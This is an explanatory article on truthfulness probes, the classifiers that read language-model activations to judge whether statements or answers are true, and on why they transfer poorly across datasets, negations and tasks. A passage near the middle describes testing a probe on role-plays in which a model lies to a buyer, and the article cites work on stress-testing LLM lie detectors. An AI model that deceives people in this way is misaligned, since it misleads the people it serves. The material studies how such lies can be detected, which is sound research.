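# Do truthfulness probes detect truth or recalled associations? Why they fail across datasets

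## What is a truthfulness probe, and what might it be detecting?

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a piece of text is true. The text may be a statement a researcher supplies or an answer the model produces. Researchers build these probes because language models give wrong answers, called hallucinations, as fluently and confidently as right ones. If the activations differ between true and false text, a probe could flag errors without looking anything up.

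Probes often score very well on the dataset their training examples came from and much worse on others, which casts doubt on what they detect. A probe may be detecting something that accompanies truth in general, or only something that correlates with truth in one dataset.

### Hidden states, layers and the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then adds to this list. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other tokens, and a small network to process each token separately. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the hidden state as a running sum of the layers' contributions up to that point. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability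 for every possible next token.

OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, two models from Meta, each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers. A typical probe uses only one of those hidden states.

Probes usually read the hidden state of a statement's last token. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last one can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this choice. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the claim was true or false. They then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto, for which the claim is true. Replacements shifted the model's verdict when made at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the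 end of the prompt, where the model was about to output its verdict. Marks and Tegmark took their probes' input from the full stop that ends the statement. When they used the last word instead, the hidden states sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true.

### How a probe works

Training a probe requires a set of statements with labels, true or false. The researcher runs each statement through the model, records one hidden state, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the recorded numbers. The model itself does not change. The simplest version is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces back to Alain and Bengio in 2016:

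p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives a total, which the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probe's output is 0.82. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that its outputs are high for the true statements in the training set and low for the false ones.

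A hidden state is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and w is an arrow in that space. The probe's output depends only on how far the point lies along the arrow, and it rises with that distance, so researchers call w a truth direction. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, between the states the probe labels true and those it labels false. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is named after this boundary.

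The formula alone doesn't justify the term "truth direction", because only the labels make a probe a truth probe. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used the same equation, layer by layer, to predict the label "hazard". Any feature that correlates with the labels in the training set can determine the direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that even if truth has its own direction, another feature may vary along a direction that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression, the standard fitting method, will then tilt w to reduce interference from that feature, so w classifies well but no longer points along truth. They instead average the hidden states of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones.

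### Measuring a probe with AUROC

A probe's accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly, depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains AUROC this way for radiology, as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

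A probe might score three true statements at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements at 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each true statement with each false one makes six pairs. The true statement scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 is only 0.6, because the true statement at 0.4 and the false one at 0.6 are on the wrong side.

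A probe that guesses gets an AUROC of about 0.5. A probe with an AUROC near 0 ranks almost every false item above almost every true one, which it cannot do without information that separates them. Reversing its output turns an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore warns that a below-chance score does not by itself show that a model has lost this information. But reversing the output helps only someone who already knows that the ranking is inverted, so an inverted probe is still useless for flagging false statements.

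### Judging a statement and predicting an error

"Truthfulness probing" refers to two tasks. A statement probe predicts whether a statement is true, using statements that a researcher has written or collected, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". An answer probe predicts the grade that a researcher gave the model's answer to a question.

The statement "Denver is in Vietnam" is false whichever model reads it, but the grade on an answer depends on the model that gave it, so switching to a better model changes the labels. A researcher can also write a false statement that no model would be likely to produce, whereas an error in the answer task is the model's own output, so the model tends to assign it a relatively high probability. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's errors as a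 form of self-knowledge, and lists AUROC among its measures. The useful hidden state can also be at a different position in the text. *Not One Belief* (2026), summarizing earlier work, places the signal in the exact tokens of the answer, such as the name or date that the question asked for.

Marks and Tegmark use only statements and explicitly exclude question answering. They treat "What country is Paris in? France" as having no truth value. The work of Liu and colleagues falls between the two tasks. They trained their probe on question-and-answer text and describe their aim as separating a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. But the wrong answers in their data came from multiple-choice options, random replacements and other models such as GPT-4, not from the model whose hidden states the probe used.

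### The original experiment

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reported one of the field's first results and introduced much of its vocabulary. They reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a statement that people used to believe this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is likely to be followed by a remark about other planets.

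The dataset contains 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, the sentences came from tables of facts. For example, the row on hydrogen gave the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and substituting a value from another, randomly chosen row gave the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, ChatGPT generated well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

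The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it had no single truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell tested it on each of six topics in turn, after training it on the other five. They tried five layers of each language model, and the table gives the accuracy at the best one, which was the 20th for OPT-6.7b and the 16th for LLaMA2-7b.

| Held-out topic | Sentences | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b |
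|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Inventions | 876 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The headline range of 71 to 83% comes from the bottom row. It slightly overstates the method's performance because the layer was chosen using the test results. The other layers averaged 0.64 to 0.69 for OPT-6.7b and 0.71 to 0.81 for LLaMA2-7b. Even these scores are higher than the 0.54 that OPT-6.7b reached when prompted with a few examples to label the sentences. The same network trained on the outputs of BERT, an older and smaller language model, also reached 0.54.

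*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the earlier figures of 0.71 and 0.83 by training 20 probes for each layer on the original sentences.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, which makes the test more like the answer task. At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.64, because it labelled about 70% of the sentences true when about half were. Raising the cut-off to 0.88 increased accuracy to 0.71. They suggest that the probe may have labelled any sentence that seemed plausible as true.

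Probes did even worse on answers to trivia questions. Servedio and colleagues had both models answer each question several times, and kept the questions that drew about as many right answers as wrong ones. Probes of the same design, trained on answers to questions from some quiz sites and tested on those from another, averaged between 0.55 and 0.60. This is a severe test because the selection prevents the probes from using a question's difficulty to predict whether an answer is right.

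### Four things the score could reflect

An accuracy of 83% has at least four possible explanations. The probe may be detecting truth in the world, the model's own judgement of what is true, the strength of the association between the things a sentence mentions, or a pattern in how the dataset was built.

Dataset regularities can be hard to see. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies have their headquarters in the United States and the other 40 are each in a different country. If we use Azaria and Mitchell's method to write one true and one false sentence per company, the true sentences name the United States 60 times but the false ones name it only about 24 times, because no American company can receive its own country as the wrong value. The rule "true if the sentence names the United States, otherwise false" is then right 68% of the time without using any facts about individual companies. Testing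 on a held-out topic guards against this rule, because a probe that has seen no sentences about headquarters cannot have learned it. The probe could still have learned a broader rule, that common values tend to be true. Servedio and colleagues object on similar grounds to the fixed templates and to the random false values, which produced odd sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

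A probe may also be detecting association, which is harder to spot because it comes from the model's training and not from the dataset. A model trained on text where "Beijing" and "China" appear together many thousands of times will link them strongly, and Marks and Tegmark name "close association" as a feature that a probe could mistake for truth. The pattern across topics fits this explanation. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that cities and companies scored high because the models' training text said more about them than about elements or animals, and associations should also be strongest for the topics covered most. BERT's low score doesn't show which of the two a probe detects, since a smaller model has learned fewer associations as well as fewer truths. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly encode whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge,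 regardless of whether the result is true.

A pair of sentences, and the same pair with "not" inserted, shows how truth and association can coincide and then separate.

| Sentence | Truth | Link between city and country |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | strong |
| Paris is in Italy. | false | weak |
| Paris is not in France. | false | strong |
| Paris is not in Italy. | true | weak |

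In a dataset of sentences like the top two, a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks association give the same output on every item, and both have an AUROC of 1. In a dataset like the bottom two, the truth probe still has an AUROC of 1, but the association probe's AUROC falls to 0. "Paris is not in France" is a conflict case, an item on which two explanations of a probe's success predict different outputs. Marks and Tegmark measured a closely related reversal in real data. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences have also failed on negated ones.

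The Paris sentences cannot show whether a probe detects truth or the model's own judgement, because any current model gets them right. Telling the two apart requires a sentence that the model gets wrong. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco that a model may place in Niger after writing "the republic of". If a model consistently answers Niger, a probe for truth should score "Tiztoutine is in Niger" low, while a probe for the model's judgement should score it high. Many experiments leave out such sentences, often for good reasons. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance that its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks for it by sampling five responses to each question. It then discards every question on which the assistant's answer disagrees with the facts. That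 suits a study of lying, but it leaves only questions on which the model's judgement matches the truth.

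## Do probes trained on true and false statements transfer to other statements?

The original probes failed on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not in Italy", which are a basic test for a probe that is supposed to detect truth.

### The original probes on negated sentences

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the neural network's design, added 10,000 sentences about capital cities, and read hidden states from three late layers. For each topic and layer, they reported the best of ten probes, which slightly inflates the scores. They then negated some of the sentences about companies and scientific facts, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give an accuracy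 near 0.5.

| Test sentences | Negations in the training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Negated scientific facts | none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Negated scientific facts | companies | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies | none | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negated companies | none | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Negated companies | scientific facts | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

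When probes were trained without negated sentences, five of their six scores on negated sentences were worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so with an accuracy of 0.82 on scientific facts, it would get about 0.18 on their negations. The actual score of 0.37 suggests that "not" changed some of the probes' outputs, but too few to do better than guessing.

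Adding negations to the training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on all the affirmative sentences, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. The probes' accuracy on the negated test sentences never rose above 0.60. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general settings. They accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but they also have conceptual doubts about training on labels at all.

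### Transfers that worked and transfers that failed

Marks and Tegmark considered some of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences confusing and built simpler datasets. They wrote 1,496 sentences such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", 354 translations such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and 1,980 number comparisons such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and another 1,980 with "smaller". They also negated the city and translation sentences, and joined pairs of city sentences with "and" or "or".

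The researchers tried to remove shortcuts that a probe could use instead of truth. When they gave a city a false country, they drew each country about as often as it appeared in the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" was not especially likely to be true. In sentences that joined two statements with "and", they made each statement true with a probability of 1/√2, or about 71%, independently of the other, so that about half of the combined sentences were true.

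Some probes transferred between very different subjects. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison labelled more than 95% of the Spanish-English translations correctly with every fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. A probe cannot learn which Spanish words match which English ones from sentences about numbers, so it must detect more than memorized word pairs. Transfer also improved with model size. These scores still need to be compared with what a classifier could achieve from the wording alone.

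Transfer also failed between sentences that looked almost the same. In LLaMA-13B, the truth direction for city sentences was nearly at right angles to the one for their negations. The direction for "larger than" pointed almost the opposite way from the one for "smaller than". Probes trained on one set of each pair did poorly on the other.

Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations:

- The model has no truth direction, only features such as the size of a number or the link between a city and its country.
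- The model has a separate truth direction for each kind of statement.
- The model has a general truth direction, but also other features that go with truth in some datasets and against it in others. A probe trained on one dataset then learns a mixture.

They favour the explanation that there is a general truth direction but other features interfere with it, partly because training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. For the city sentences, most of this gain was on negated translations, so training on sentences with "not" may only have made the probe more accurate on other sentences with "not". But training on both kinds of number comparison also improved transfer to sentences with quite different structures, which is harder to explain that way.

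### Separating truth from probable text

Language models predict text, so a probe might only detect whether a sentence is probable. To test this, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. Probes trained on these passages learned to recognize probable text without any truth labels.

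These probes did well on the translations, where the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence had a 0.95 correlation with its truth. They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative. (In an online comment, Marks put it at −0.89 for the negated translations.) Probes trained on truth labels often still did well on negated sentences, so they must use more than the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their sentences cannot distinguish truth from common belief, because they chose only uncontroversial ones.

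### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can read a feature that plays no part in the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark therefore altered hidden states along a probe's truth direction and measured how the model's verdict changed. They gave LLaMA-2 a prompt containing two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third to label. If the third translation was false, they added the truth direction to a small group of hidden states, scaled to give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. If it was true, they subtracted the same amount.

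The effect is the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages +0.6 for true translations and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.2. If the intervention raises the average for false translations to +0.3, the increase is 0.9, so the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means nothing changed. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false translations TRUE as confidently as it did the true ones. The table gives the effects on false translations in LLaMA-2-13B.

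| Probe's training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Probes built from the difference of averages had much stronger effects than logistic regression probes, although both classified the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction affects the model.

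The direction for probable text had nearly the same effect as the direction for "larger than", even though it came from passages with no truth labels. This casts doubt on the claim that these interventions act on truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between probability and truth in the translations may explain the result, but they leave the question open. All the altered sentences were affirmative translations, in which truth, probability and the association between the two words are usually correlated, so strengthening any of them could push the model towards TRUE. In LLaMA-2-70B, the direction for probable text was less effective at making true translations look false, with an effect of 0.27 against 0.95 for the direction from cities and their negations.

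### Why "not" can invert a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a sentence as:

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for sentences of that type on that topic, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true among affirmative sentences and from true to false among negated ones. Hidden states of individual sentences scatter around these averages because sentences differ in many other ways.

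| Sentence | τ | p | τ·p | h − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The product τ·p is +1 for both sentences that pair Paris with France and −1 for both that pair it with Italy, so a probe along t_P would behave like the association probe described earlier. But τ·p is also the truth value of each sentence with "not" removed. A model that first computed whether Paris is in France and applied the negation later would show the same pattern. Negated sentences alone therefore can't show whether t_P tracks association or the truth of the sentence without "not".

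Now suppose that a researcher trains a probe only on affirmative sentences. Since p is always +1, true and false sentences differ only along t_G + t_P, and the probe learns this sum as its truth direction. With the average μ removed, its score for a negated sentence is:

τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The mixed terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the two directions are at right angles. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe ranks true negated sentences above false ones. If t_P is longer, it ranks false ones above true ones. If the two have the same length, it cannot separate true negated sentences from false ones.

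In two dimensions, for example, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), so the probe learns the direction (1, 2). "Paris is in France" is at (1, 2) and scores 1 + 4 = 5, while "Paris is in Italy" scores −5. "Paris is not in Italy" is true, but it is at (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while the false "Paris is not in France" scores 3. The probe therefore ranks the affirmative pair correctly but reverses the negated pair, although t_G alone would rank all four sentences correctly. If t_P were only (0, 0.5), the probe would learn (1, 0.5) and rank the negated pair correctly too, with the true negation scoring 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the false one −0.75.

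Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences removes the problem. The t_P terms then cancel when the true sentences are averaged, since ½[(t_G + t_P) + (t_G − t_P)] = t_G. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark got better transfer when they trained on statements together with their opposites.

Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G and t_P at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B from statements on five topics and tested them on a sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences but close to 0 for negated ones. Classifiers trained on affirmative and negated English sentences also worked on German translations, with accuracies only a few percentage points lower. Models from the Gemma and Mistral families had a similar pair of directions.

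Another reason for poor transfer is that the model evidently has features that correlate with truth only within one topic, and a probe trained on that topic can use them. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it failed on other topics. These features are a reason to train on many datasets, as Liu and colleagues did.

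Bürger and colleagues also tested their classifier on lies. They gave the model role-plays, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer, and collected 208 replies. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, and the test used only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies. It left out the other 104, many of which might be harder to classify. The classifier, which uses t_G and separate cut-offs for affirmative and negated sentences, separated the lies from the honest replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

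### The balance changes from layer to layer

The derivation implies that a probe trained on affirmative sentences should be inverted on negated ones at layers where t_P is longer than t_G, and should recover at layers where t_G is longer. Measurements that can check this come from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi. They trained linear probes on Marks and Tegmark's city sentences at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the negations.

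From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmative sentences. But on negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and became high only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues also estimated how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states lay along each direction.

| Layer | Share along t_G | Share along t_P | Predicted ranking of negated sentences |
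|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | inverted |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | close to guessing |
| 16 | larger than t_P's share | falling | correct |

The last column applies the derivation, treating each share as proportional to the squared length of the direction. The results agree with the measured inversion and recovery. They are also consistent with Bürger and colleagues' finding that, at layer 12, the direction learned from affirmative sentences failed to separate true negated sentences from false ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property.

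Marks and Tegmark had seen the same change in LLaMA-2-13B. The truth directions for the cities and negated cities datasets were opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association" and the later ones a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both datasets.

The early probes must have used more than sentence polarity, which Poulis and colleagues describe as what those probes mainly capture. All the training sentences were affirmative, so polarity could not separate the true ones from the false. The probes needed something that differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", and association is an obvious candidate.

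Levinstein and Herrmann's results do not fit neatly with this account, because their probes read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where t_G should have been dominant, and still scored below chance. The choice of language model may explain the difference. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. For the more capable models, the choice of probe made almost no difference.

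Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P to be about equal. The model's failures on two topics may therefore reflect the choice of layer as much as its ability.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

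Poulis and colleagues then varied how hard the statements were to judge. At layer 25, probes trained on single sentences about cities transferred well to negations and to pairs joined by "and". They did much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

A probe trained and tested on sentences listing only two cities was almost perfect. With two cities, the model can judge "exactly 2" by checking whether both are in the country, without counting. Performance dropped with three cities. On five-city lists, a probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists had 0.57.

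The facts about the cities were of the same kind throughout, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. But Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the counting questions. If it could not, there may have been no correct judgement for a probe to find. The score of 0.82 shows that the hidden states carried some information about the labels, though that information could be specific to the task. The sentences also got longer as they got harder.

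Arithmetic gave similar results. The false equations had answers within 10 of the correct ones, so they were not obviously absurd. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual sentences at layer 25, but did much worse on equations with two operations. Probes trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on equations with three.

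The text around a statement also affects transfer. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual sentences, the truth directions found with this instruction were almost at right angles to those found without it. Probes trained without the instruction lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested with it. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, however. Adding an instruction also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly without an instruction but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with one.

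Replacing the instruction with the meaningless "Green table running bright." also changed the truth direction, but less, and did not bring the same improvement. Keeping the question but removing the final "Answer" left the directions close to the original ones, so the question alone did not explain the change. The model is about to answer at that final word, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming answer. The difficulty with counting recurred in three other models, but all four had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models might do better.

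### Broader tests

The most extensive comparison is *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Its author, mishajw (2024), trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets included Marks and Tegmark's sentences, film reviews, news topics and science questions. Each probe's score on a dataset is its "recovered accuracy", which is its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset.

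From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on datasets they had not trained on. The best probe recovered 92.8% on average. It used the difference of averages at layer 21 and was trained on questions about which category a text belongs to. Its success on the other datasets after such narrow training is good evidence for a shared signal.

Recovered accuracy can make weak probes look good, as commenters on the post pointed out. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right only 62.5% of the time, random guessing recovers 80% of its accuracy. mishajw replied that the reference accuracies seemed sensible, but the post does not list them. The comparison also leaves out the hardest test in this section, because its city, translation and number sets already mix statements with their negations or opposites. The datasets also clustered by source paper, and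 each paper had its own prompt format, so some of the transfer may depend on format.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract plausible but false answers, 94.6% of the probes that transferred well seemed to measure more than how likely the text was. Many of them still did worse than prompting the model.

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on single statements also work on more complex statements and on answers to questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on statements joined by "and" or "or" for every topic, though on three topics they did worse with "or". They also worked on MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exam questions), on trivia questions, and on questions about a passage in the prompt. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding example questions with wrong answers to the prompt made almost no difference,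 so the probes seem to respond to the last answer rather than the general accuracy of the text.

As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers. On sentences about animals, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The separation between true and false statements must therefore come from what the model learned in training, which could be associations or truth.

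Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's own answers. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. The probe therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

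## Do probes that predict a model's own errors transfer to other tasks?

Bao and colleagues' statement probe missed most of a model's wrong trivia answers. An answer probe, which is trained on the model's own graded answers, should detect such errors better. This kind of probe usually beats the model's own output probabilities on new questions from its training dataset, but it usually loses that advantage on a different kind of task.

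### Reading the hidden state of the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested linear probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They used Mistral-7b, Llama3-8b and the instruction-tuned version of each. Their ten datasets cover trivia, film roles, factual questions that need several steps, questions about a supplied document, maths problems, sentiment in film reviews, and three kinds of common-sense reasoning. The models answered freely, at any length. Orgad and colleagues graded each answer against a reference answer, discarded refusals, and trained the probes to predict the grade.

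Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the response or of the question. But in an answer such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues located this exact answer in each response, using a language model where simple matching failed, and read the hidden state of the exact answer's last token. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-trained Mistral model. The baseline in the first row uses no probe, only the lowest score the model assigned to any token of the exact answer.

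| Method | Trivia | Pronoun reference | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output score, no probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the probe from the end of the response to the exact answer sometimes improves it only slightly. For the instruction-trained Llama model on trivia, the move raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83. The probe at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so its score can reflect only the question and how the model processes it.

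Orgad and colleagues also had the models answer each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. These probes recognized questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. These scores measure how well each probe separated one pattern from all the others, not right answers from wrong ones. Still, the gap suggests that uncertainty is easier to detect from the hidden states than an error the model makes consistently.

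They then used the correctness probe to choose one of the 30 answers. This raised accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 points, on questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. All 30 answers were to the same question, so the probe must have used something about the answers and not only the question's difficulty.

### Transfer among ten datasets

To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues took each dataset as the target, found the layer and token that worked best on it, and trained probes at that position on each of the other nine datasets. They scored each pair as the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards could count as a success. Both choices make transfer look better than it would be in practice, where nobody knows the best layer and token for a new task or whether the probe ranks its answers backwards.

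Orgad and colleagues found that most pairs of training and test datasets gave an AUROC above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the output-score baseline. The main exceptions were pairs that require similar skills. Probes transferred among trivia, multi-step factual questions and film roles, and among the three common-sense datasets. Transfer between trivia and maths was asymmetric, which they could not explain. They conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

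Comparing a probe with the baseline helps show whether the probe is worth training, since there is little reason to train one that does no better than the model's own output scores. The comparison is weaker evidence about what the probe detects. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75 can miss different errors, in which case combining them would beat either alone. The baseline's AUROC also varies widely between datasets. In the instruction-trained Mistral model, it is 0.87 on film reviews but 0.48 on Winogrande, one of the common-sense datasets, so a probe that matches the baseline predicts errors well on the reviews but no better than chance on Winogrande.

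### Seven tasks and seven directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the probes' directions as well as their scores. It used seven datasets: three of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of questions about a passage (SQuAD), one of biology questions (BioASQ), and two of maths problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). A language model graded the answers. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the final token, and two other models gave similar results.

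Probes trained on any of the three general factual datasets worked on the other two, while probes trained on biology or maths did poorly on other tasks. Performance still dropped sharply when probes were trained on six tasks together and tested on the seventh. A more complex classifier, which routed each hidden state to one of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

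The cut-off between accepted and rejected answers also transfers poorly. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task it was not trained on. With the default cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. Their strictest correction lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

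They suggest that transfer fails because hidden states cluster by task, with the split between right and wrong answers much less visible. That could explain the problem with cut-offs. If a new task shifts all hidden states by the same amount, every score also shifts by the same amount, and a cut-off chosen on other tasks no longer fits. But such a shift doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the lower AUROC must come from some other difference between the tasks.

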